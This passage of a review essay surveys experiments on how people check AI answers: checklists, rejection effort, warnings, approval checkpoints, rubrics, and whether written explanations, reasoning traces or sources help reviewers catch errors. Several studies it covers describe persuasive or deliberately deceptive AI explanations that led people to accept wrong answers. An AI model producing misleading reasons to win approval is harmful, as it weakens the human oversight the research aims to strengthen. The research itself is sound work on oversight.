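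A second possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote the checklists for its own answers. If it gave a wrong answer because it had misread the question, the same misreading could have kept the most important point off the list. In the Lojban example, the first four points follow GPT-4's own breakdown of the sentence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because every list for a wrong answer included something useful. To test this properly, researchers would need another group with lists from an expert or a different model. Today's models would probably write better lists than a 2023 model did, but people would also be using those lists to check answers with less obvious mistakes.

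The freelancers may also have known too little to use even the good points. Recchia and colleagues note that many of the points were not straightforward and would have taken a long time to research thoroughly. This could explain why the list brought no benefit, but it explains the small harm less well, since a list that people cannot use should have no effect. Wasted time is a better explanation of the harm. I suspect that lack of knowledge and wasted time both played a part.

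### Rules on the screen

Online raters often work with a short set of criteria. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each person saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table had a figure above it for one year and one category of emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the reviewer had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

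The rules for a correct figure appeared at the bottom of every screen. The figure had to cover the whole company, be an absolute amount, not a percentage, be in tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent, and belong to the right category (direct emissions, emissions from purchased electricity, or other indirect emissions). These rules were effectively a short checklist. Everyone saw them, so the experiment can't show whether they helped, but it does show which errors people missed with the rules in view.

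| What the reviewer had to judge | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| A figure with a digit wrong | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules on the screen | 31% |
| A correct figure that required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity | 21% |

Reviewers did well when they could compare the figure with the table, and badly when they had to understand and apply a rule. They were least likely to catch the error that the on-screen rules described. Each percentage is based on very few tables, so the results could change considerably with different examples. Even so, the gap is wide enough to justify caution about assuming that a criterion works just because reviewers can see it.

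Reviewers did not seem to slow down when a figure was wrong. They spent an average of 54 seconds on the incorrect figures and 55 on the correct ones.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Beck and colleagues also varied what reviewers had to do after marking a figure as wrong. Half could move on, while the other half had to find the correct value in the table and type it in. Accepting a figure took one click for both groups. The reviewers who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more mistakes.

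The abstract of the journal version, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), mentions only this drawback. The full results in the earlier version also show that the same reviewers rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for reviewers who did not have to type anything, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. For accuracy to rise while reviewers accepted more mistakes, the false alarm rate must have fallen by more than the catch rate did.

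In signal detection terms, the extra work seems mostly to have shifted reviewers' criterion towards acceptance. Having to find the right value may have stopped some people from rejecting figures on a vague suspicion, and others from rejecting figures they had good reason to doubt.

Review forms can easily create the same imbalance. If a rater has to justify each "fail" in writing but not each "pass", passing is quicker. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group rejects. A simpler remedy would be to require equal work for either verdict, for example by having reviewers always point to the relevant cell in the table. The experiment did not test either remedy.

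Two other changes that might have made people more careful had no clear effect. Half the reviewers could win a 75 pence bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made no difference.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else that Beck and colleagues measured, including age and sex. Among the 1,230 reviewers who had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, the more sceptical caught more of the mistakes. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. More than half the figures that counted towards the score were wrong, which favoured sceptical reviewers. If only one figure in ten were wrong, their extra false alarms would reduce their accuracy more, and they might lose their advantage.

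### Warnings and compulsory approval

An easier approach is to tell reviewers beforehand that the system makes mistakes, or that they will be responsible for the result. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tried both with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. Despite the title, nobody used a checklist. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants and the participants chose the best five.

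The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high scores but did not meet an essential requirement, and one had a low score because the software failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

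The warning about errors led to some extra checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15 of the more detailed pages, compared with 8 in the basic group. In the second, the warned group spent 32 seconds on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 in the basic group. But the warned group did not choose significantly better applicants in either task. The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

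Extra checking may still help despite these results. People who opened more detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, although they may have been more careful or more able to begin with. The task was easy enough that every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

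The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72), although their decisions were no better. Part of the higher rating may be an accurate report of what they did. Two of the four questions behind it asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's scores without checking, and the warned group had looked at more information. The rest could be the false reassurance that people fear from checklists.

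Designers can go further and require a person's approval before the system continues. CoSLR, an AI system for writing reviews of scientific literature, requires a researcher to approve the search strategy, select the papers and approve the final report. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people used CoSLR for about 15 minutes and then completed a questionnaire. When asked how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking", 22 chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, 22 were neutral and 19 reported low trust.

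Islam and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that a third of users would click through the checkpoints without reading anything. They measured an attitude with a single question and did not observe how anyone used the checkpoints. Some participants may have taken "additional" in the question to mean checking beyond the approvals they had already given. The study also had no comparison group without checkpoints and did not assess the quality of the summaries, so it cannot show whether the trust was misplaced. About 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand.

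The design of the checkpoints is a stronger reason for concern. A user can pass each one with a single confirmation, and the record looks the same whether or not they read the material. Cockpit crews who recited their replies from memory left the same kind of record. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring users to do more than confirm at the stages where a mistake would do the most harm, such as opening a cited source or comparing a particular claim with the evidence. They have not yet tested whether this catches more errors.

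### Agreement is not correctness

A rubric breaks a judgement about an AI's answer into narrower, often yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer follows the instructions or cites a source. Rubrics are attractive partly because they may make raters agree more. When nobody has established the right answers in advance, agreement is often the only available measure of quality.

Agreement between reviewers can be a misleading measure of their accuracy. In the emissions experiment, 82% of reviewers gave the right verdict on the figure with a wrong digit, but 79% gave the wrong verdict on the correct figure that required specialist knowledge. Two reviewers picked at random would agree about 70% of the time on the first figure and about 67% of the time on the second, so someone who saw only the agreement rates would think the reviewers had handled both about equally well.

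Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between raters may overstate quality when they have all seen the same AI suggestions. They cite Fort and Sagot, who found that people correcting a computer's labels made more systematic errors, while people labelling text from scratch made more random ones. Random errors are easier to deal with because a second rater will often catch what the first one missed.

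A rubric could have the same drawback if it directs every rater to the same features. Suppose three raters each catch 60% of wrong answers, and their misses are independent. Together they will catch about 94%, so sending an answer to an expert whenever any rater rejects it would work well, though it would also send the expert more false alarms. If a rubric instead leads all three to catch the same 60%, they agree perfectly, but the second and third raters add nothing. A rubric that raised each rater's catch rate to 70% but made their misses identical would improve individual performance and agreement, yet the three together would catch only 70% of wrong answers, down from about 94%.

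This is a calculation about what could happen. None of the studies described here compared human raters with and without a rubric, so we can't tell from them how much rubrics raise agreement or whether they also raise correctness. A useful test would include a group of raters working without the rubric and use answers that experts had already marked right or wrong. It would report the catch rate and false alarm rate for individuals and for the raters combined. It would also need a good variety of errors. The lack of variety is the main weakness of the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which each group made more than 600 judgements of wrong answers, but only of the same twelve answers, all from one model.

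## When do explanations lead reviewers to accept wrong answers?

Unlike a checklist, which shows reviewers where to look, an explanation gives them reasons to believe the answer. A language model can produce such reasons for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, so an explanation helps reviewers catch errors only if they can tell bad reasons from good ones.

Researchers have tested several quite different kinds of explanation. Some highlight the parts of the input that most influenced a prediction, for example by colouring an area of an X-ray. Others show a model simple enough to read, such as a formula that adds a fixed amount to a flat's price for each bathroom. With language models, the explanation is usually a free-text reason, a few sentences that argue for the answer. Some systems display a reasoning trace, which is the text a model generates while working towards its answer,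 or a summary of that text.

Explanations differ in how closely they are tied to what the model did. A visible formula is the model itself. Software calculates highlighting from the model's workings, though only approximately. A free-text reason may have no such connection. For their experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to a question was correct, then why the incorrect answer was correct, and got a tidy paragraph each time.

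People often read a model's explanation as an account of how the system works. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 people interviewed saw ChatGPT's replies as at least partly a faithful description of how it had reached its answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers from DeepSeek R1 and asked whether the accompanying text helped them understand how the AI had got to the answer. People said yes 83% of the time for reasons that a different model had written afterwards, but only 56.5% of the time for R1's own reasoning trace.

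A reviewer can still use an unfaithful reason if it contains claims they can check, but they can't conclude that the model reached its answer sensibly just because the reason sounds sensible.

### Four ways to lower the catch rate

Reviewers may take an explanation as a sign of competence and trust the answer because it came with reasons, however good or bad those reasons are. The explanation may contain an argument the reviewer cannot rebut. It may add so much to read that the reviewer misses something they would otherwise have noticed. Or the reviewer may check only the points it raises.

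Each of these mechanisms would produce a different result in an experiment. If reasons persuade people merely by looking competent, people should accept both right and wrong answers more readily, which is a shift in the criterion. If the argument itself persuades them, they should accept more wrong answers when the arguments for those answers are better. Overload should make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones even when the explanation is perfectly accurate. Anchoring should make them miss errors that the explanation does not mention.

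Much of the concern goes back to two papers from 2021. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model. People who could see the model's formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its estimates. The formula was accurate and contained no argument for accepting the estimates, so the most likely reason is information overload, which the researchers also suggested.

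### Written reasons and the readiness to accept

Kim and colleagues tested free-text explanations on 308 American adults, recruited online without regard to expertise. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI gave an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, some with a paragraph of explanation, some with three clickable sources, and some with both.

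The table gives average catch rates and false alarm rates, along with d′ (how well people told wrong answers from right ones) and c (how ready they were to accept an answer), both calculated from those averages.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
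| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean that people found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones. Kim and colleagues caused this deliberately by choosing questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly.

Adding an explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers. They rejected fewer right answers and caught fewer wrong ones, and their ability to tell the two apart changed little. Without sources, the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. That drop is small enough to be chance on its own, but the share also fell when sources were present, from 31.8% to 23.1%, which undid most of the benefit of the sources.

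People's ratings fit the idea that they take explanations as a sign of competence. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI's justification 5.52 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. They wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when a wrong answer came alone, but only 28% of the time when it came with an explanation. Some treated a missing explanation as a warning, and 28 participants wrote that they went against the AI's answer when it gave no reasons.

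There is also a little evidence of anchoring. People opened the sources slightly less often when an explanation was also shown, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.086). Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. People caught 37% of the wrong answers when they opened sources, compared with 24% when they didn't. Some of that gap may exist because people chose whether to open the sources, and more careful reviewers may have done so more often. The sources in this experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which an AI's sources often are not.

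Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the population figures were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or roughly half. People caught 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have been easier. People still accepted about 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, although each explanation was a paragraph of fewer than 180 words.

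Even a neutrally worded explanation can make people more likely to follow an AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 lay participants predicted whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive explanation had less effect, perhaps because the exaggeration put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

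In an unplanned follow-up analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, even though participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Real reviewers seldom get such feedback.

### Good reasons for a wrong conclusion

*Fool Me Once*, by Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays and decided whether a finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia, was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw only the suggestion for a quarter of the cases, and for the rest they also saw a written explanation, a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, or both.

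Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants who had only the written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who had both the written explanation and the heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only the heat map.

Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. An explanation can describe real features of an image and still support the wrong diagnosis. When the explanation was largely true but the suggestion was wrong, participants agreed with the AI about 10 points more often than when they saw no explanation, which was the clearest harm from written explanations. We would expect this if people find such arguments hard to rebut, since checking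 the claims one by one would mostly confirm them.

But the participants also responded to the mere presence of text. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they did better with text than with a heat map, because they were more likely to agree with the AI despite the poor explanation. That tendency to agree helps when the AI is right but hurts when it is wrong. Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, and most were only moderately significant, so the individual figures are less certain than the general pattern.

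Participants liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They also judged the AI to be 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, though its accuracy was the same. A hospital that chose an aid by asking its doctors would have picked the written explanations, which left participants most vulnerable to the AI's mistakes.

Medical training did not prevent the problem. It may have reduced it, but the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. The experiment also did not test radiologists.

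*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tests how people respond to wrong answers backed by the strongest arguments the experimenters could make. In the experiment, 589 Americans rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdicts, many of which were wrong, and could change their ratings. Some people saw only the verdicts, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3.

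| Effect of a wrong verdict on belief (five-point scale) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding a reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The bare verdict did most of the damage, and the reason added somewhat under half as much again.

People found reasons less convincing when the conclusion did not follow from the premises, so they were not responding only to the presence of text. But people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against misleading reasons than others. Trust in AI predicted how far people followed a wrong verdict, but did not significantly change how much adding a reason swayed them.

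Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may partly reflect what people believed beforehand. Someone who already suspects that a headline is false can't change their rating much when an honest explanation confirms the suspicion, but can change it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it. The researchers also filtered the explanations for quality, so the experiment is closer to a stress test than to an estimate of the effect of ordinary AI mistakes. On the other hand, GPT-3 is a very old model, and current models produce far better arguments.

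### Wrong reasons for a right answer

Approving a right answer for a bad reason doesn't lower a reviewer's catch rate, but it may cause harm later if the reviewer learns the bad reason and applies it to the next case.

*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 160 people who were not experts in architecture. Participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, first alone, then with one of four levels of help from GPT-4o, and then alone again. In one group, GPT-4o's explanations described features that did not belong to the style it had named.

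| Help in the middle stage | Accuracy afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| AI's classification only | 65% |
| Classification and correct explanation | 73% |
| Classification and incorrect explanation | 63% |

Spitzer and colleagues call the gap between correct and incorrect explanations significant, but the p-value is 0.085, above the usual threshold of 0.05. People who had seen incorrect explanations did about as well afterwards as people who had seen none. The stronger evidence comes from a questionnaire in which participants described the three styles in their own words and a language model marked the answers. Those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 55%, compared with 62% for those who had seen only the classifications (p = 0.046).

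So people seem to have picked up some false ideas about the styles without becoming clearly worse at recognising them. They could still learn from the photographs and the AI's labels, and they could open a correct description of each style. A lay reviewer checking legal or scientific answers may have only the explanations to learn from. Wrong explanations might do more harm there, though no experiment described here has tested this.

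Spitzer and colleagues also report that people did worse during the assisted stage when the explanations were incorrect. Similarly, Kayser and colleagues found that misleading heat maps on X-rays led participants to reject correct suggestions. Poor explanations can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed errors, at least when the reviewer knows enough to notice that something is wrong.

### Screening proposals

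In August 2026 Okoone, a technology consultancy, reported that AI explanations had weakened the judgement of people screening early-stage innovations. Okoone does not name its source, but the study design and numbers match a 2025 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*.

In this field experiment, 228 people made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 entries to a global health competition should advance. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw both the recommendation and a written rationale. Okoone calls all the evaluators experienced, but according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156, about two thirds, were non-expert volunteers from the community.

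Lane and colleagues found that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with written rationales. The rationales made people follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions further. People followed the AI most when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Okoone reports that adding rationales removed the improvement altogether, but the researchers' own summary deserves more weight.

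According to Okoone, people who worked alone agreed with the AI's unseen recommendations 54% of the time, while people who saw them agreed about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. These figures suggest that the recommendation itself influenced people much more than the rationale did. The rationales seem to have mattered mainly when the AI recommended rejection. In those cases, they led people to reject more of the entries that a panel of four experts wanted to advance. Lane and colleagues similarly worry that rationales may lead people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

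Nobody yet knows which entries will succeed, so the panel's opinion may be wrong. But the asymmetry still matters for anyone designing a review process, because a wrongly rejected proposal usually disappears and nobody discovers the mistake.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace might be safer than a reason written afterwards, because the reviewer can follow the work and spot the step that went wrong, or it might be worse, because it is longer, harder to follow and looks like a person thinking hard. Palod and colleagues compared the two by giving 125 people who had finished high school problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They wanted participants who knew enough to engage with an explanation but not enough to solve the problem.

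Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The table leaves out a group that read arguments on both sides.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasons in favour, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

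In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without a trace, but accepted many more right answers with one, so traces seem to have helped them a little. Reasons written after the answer raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though by only about four points for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that both traces and written reasons persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, but their figures for traces do not support this.

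The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation. Participants said they could not solve some of the problems, which is the usual position of a lay reviewer. On those problems, they judged 59% of answers correctly with the trace and 47% without any explanation.

None of this is strong evidence in favour of traces either. With about 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. Only the gains on right answers are about that large.

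More worryingly, people judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They were right in 56% of those judgements, compared with 67% when they did not find it helpful, and they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36%. Finding a trace helpful was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. People may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, so this does not prove that finding it helpful caused the mistakes.

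### Harm, benefit or neither

On average, explanations seem neither to improve nor to harm the accuracy of people's decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, which found that people often do no better with explanations based on features or rules than with the AI's prediction alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

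*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail how an average effect of zero can arise. In its experiment, 27 people did visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
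| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer made people more accurate without making them more confident, and the explanation did the opposite.

There are also exceptions to the average. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people answered law-school admission questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was wrong on 40% of them. When it was wrong, people who saw only its answer chose the correct one 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw its written explanation. Those who saw the explanation also agreed with ChatGPT-5 more often when it was right (89.2%, compared with 62.5%). Each group had only 20 people, and the paper gives the same test statistic for two different measures, so at least one of those figures may be an error. Still, the gain is large, and it fits the finding by Vasconcelos and others that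 explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check.

Even where the average really is close to zero, it is an average of accuracy, which can hide a fall in the catch rate, as it did for the invented reviewer with an aid. Suppose that an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by *a* percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by *b*. If the AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the reviewer's accuracy changes by

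*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*

If the explanation makes people more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong, *a* and *b* are about equal. If both are 7 points, accuracy does not change when the AI is right half the time, as in the experiments by Kim and Palod. When the AI is right 70% of the time, the level that Kayser and colleagues used, accuracy rises by 2.8 points, which would be hard to detect in a study of ordinary size. At 90%, it rises by 5.6 points. In all three cases the catch rate falls by 7 points.

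## When do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

In many of the experiments where explanations didn't help, reviewers had to do nearly as much work with the explanation as without it. For example, a doctor who doubted an AI's written account of an X-ray still had to read the X-ray. Several research groups have tested whether reviewers behave differently when an explanation makes errors quick to find.

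### Over-reliance as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong answers because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. On this view, over-reliance is at least partly a choice and not a fixed bias. They draw on behavioural economics, where each way of doing a task has drawbacks, such as time and mental effort, and benefits, such as pay or a good result. People roughly judge what each approach is worth to them, called its subjective utility, and choose the one that seems worth most, usually without consciously working it out.

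A reviewer who sees an AI's answer can rely on it, which takes almost no effort but lets errors through, or can engage with the task by solving it alone or verifying the answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes engaging take less effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues think most earlier experiments used explanations that didn't reduce this effort. For instance, when an AI explained its answer to a reading-comprehension question in prose, reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

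They give no formula, but a simple rule captures the main idea. A reviewer checks an answer when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would find the error, *L* is the reviewer's loss from missing it, and *c* is the verification cost.

Suppose a reviewer thinks one answer in five is wrong, expects a check to find three quarters of errors, and loses £2 for each error missed. A check is then worth 30p on average. If it takes eight minutes and the reviewer values their time at 5p a minute, it costs 40p, so the reviewer skips it. The table shows how two kinds of explanation could change this decision.

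| Shown to the reviewer | *p* | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Does the reviewer check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.20 | 30p | 40p | No |
| Answer and a pointer to the line that settles it | 0.20 | 30p | 10p | Yes |
| Answer and a persuasive paragraph | 0.04 | 6p | 40p | No |
| Answer, pointer and paragraph | 0.04 | 6p | 10p | No |

The pointer lowers *c*, the effort of checking, which prompts reviewers to check. Adding the paragraph cancels this benefit because it lowers *p*, the perceived chance of an error, so far that even a quick check seems like a waste of time. Something like this may have happened in the study by Kim and colleagues, where people caught fewer errors with sources and explanations than with sources alone.

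The rule counts only the reviewer's own loss. An online rater whose work nobody audits loses almost nothing by missing an error, however much it harms other people, and so has little reason to check. The reviewer's knowledge affects *d*. If the reviewer expected a check to find only one error in ten, the check would be worth 4p, and the pointer would not prompt it either. The rule also assumes that accepting an answer takes no effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can use the AI's answer, works by making acceptance take more effort.

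### Five maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 American online workers. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them real, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a line drawn on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers counted every acceptance of a wrong suggestion as over-reliance.

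The table gives the main effect sizes. The paper does not state their units, but they appear to be log-odds. On that scale, a drop of 1 divides the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 2.7.

| Comparison | Drop in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn route instead of none, easy maze (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Drawn route instead of none, medium maze (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
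| Drawn route instead of none, hard maze (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawn route instead of written directions, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawn route instead of written directions, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

On hard mazes, the drawn route lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of nearly six. It made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes. Written directions, which take about as much work to follow as the maze takes to solve, did no better or worse than no explanation, so in this task people did not seem to trust the AI more just because it had explained itself.

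A small exploratory experiment made the errors more obvious. In one version, the drawn route stopped at the wall, and in another it changed colour after the wall. Nobody who saw the colour change accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it, and each was shown about three wrong suggestions. The design has limited practical use, because software that can detect a route crossing a wall could withdraw the suggestion instead.

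Over-reliance shrank when a correct answer earned another 49 cents. This is the best evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice, since a fixed bias should not respond to pay. The bonus in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues may have failed to make people more careful because it averaged less than a penny per figure checked.

In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work. The 76 participants could give up part of their pay to work with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 (roughly 2 cents per maze) for a drawn route than for written directions, and about 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on easy ones.

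Other evidence fits the account less well. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong directives, although they only had to glance at a gauge to check them. Perhaps glancing took more effort than it seems while they were tracking a target, or perhaps they had little to lose. But if researchers choose the values for effort and loss after seeing the results, the rule can fit almost any behaviour. To test it properly, they would have to measure *p* and *c* beforehand.

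Mazes are also an unusually favorable test of the account, because every explanation for a wrong answer contained a visible error and everyone knows that a route can't cross a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped those studies early because the effect did not appear to be large. They think even the longer passages were too easy to skim, which is plausible, since many participants described skimming them. Still, the published support comes from a task the researchers adopted after a more realistic one had given disappointing results.

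### Hard to work out or hard to decide

A different kind of difficulty produced nearly the opposite pattern. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people with university degrees to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against the suggestion.

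Zhang and colleagues measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. A biography scored 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if their choices looked like random guesses. The 14 biographies with wrong suggestions ranged from 0.10, where about 92% of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

People accepted more wrong suggestions as the biographies became harder. The highlights reduced this over-reliance on easy biographies. The published odds ratios imply that for the easiest biography, the odds of accepting the wrong suggestion were about 2.4 times as high without highlights as with them. The benefit disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5. For the hardest biography, the odds were about 1.4 times as high with highlights, so the highlights may have done harm there.

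The change with difficulty was barely significant for acceptance of wrong suggestions (p = 0.039) and not significant for choosing the right profession (p = 0.118). At every level of difficulty, people did worse with a wrong suggestion than with no AI, whether or not they saw highlights. Zhang and colleagues did not analyse the correct suggestions, so it is unclear whether the highlights on easy biographies helped people tell correct suggestions from wrong ones or just made them more willing to reject any suggestion.

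Explanations helped with the hardest mazes but not the easy ones, and with the easy biographies but not the hardest. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two experiments used different kinds of difficulty. A big maze takes longer, but a patient person will find the exit. A biography is hard when more than one profession fits it, and it takes no longer to read than an easy one.

Both results might follow from one principle, that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check than to work out. The hard cases fit this well. Following a line drawn through a large maze is much quicker than searching for a route. In a hard biography, however, a highlighted word such as "patients" (an invented example) would fit a surgeon and a psychologist equally well, so the reader would still have to weigh the whole text.

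The easy cases fit the rule less well. Working out the answer already took little effort in both tasks, so explanations should have made little difference in either, but they helped with the biographies. One possible reason for the difference is that people accepted so few wrong suggestions on easy mazes that a drawn route could hardly reduce the number. Another is that someone who already has a profession in mind can see that the highlighted words are poor evidence for a different one. The highlights would then raise *p* without lowering *c*, which would mainly benefit people who could nearly do the task without help.

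### What makes an answer verifiable

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the best cases to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. They think it matters much less, for a single decision, whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

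If an explanation shows a route through a maze and the route crosses a wall, a reviewer who knows the rules of mazes can see the error without any other information. A contradiction inside an explanation can expose an error in a similar way, as it seems to have done for some of the people Kim and colleagues tested.

Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that an AI has wrongly labelled as positive. The AI highlights the sentences that influenced it most, in which the writer praises the special effects and the theme. Checking those sentences doesn't reveal the error, because they are in the review and they are positive. But the writer goes on to criticise the characters and finally calls the film terrible. A reader has to read the rest of the review to discover that, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

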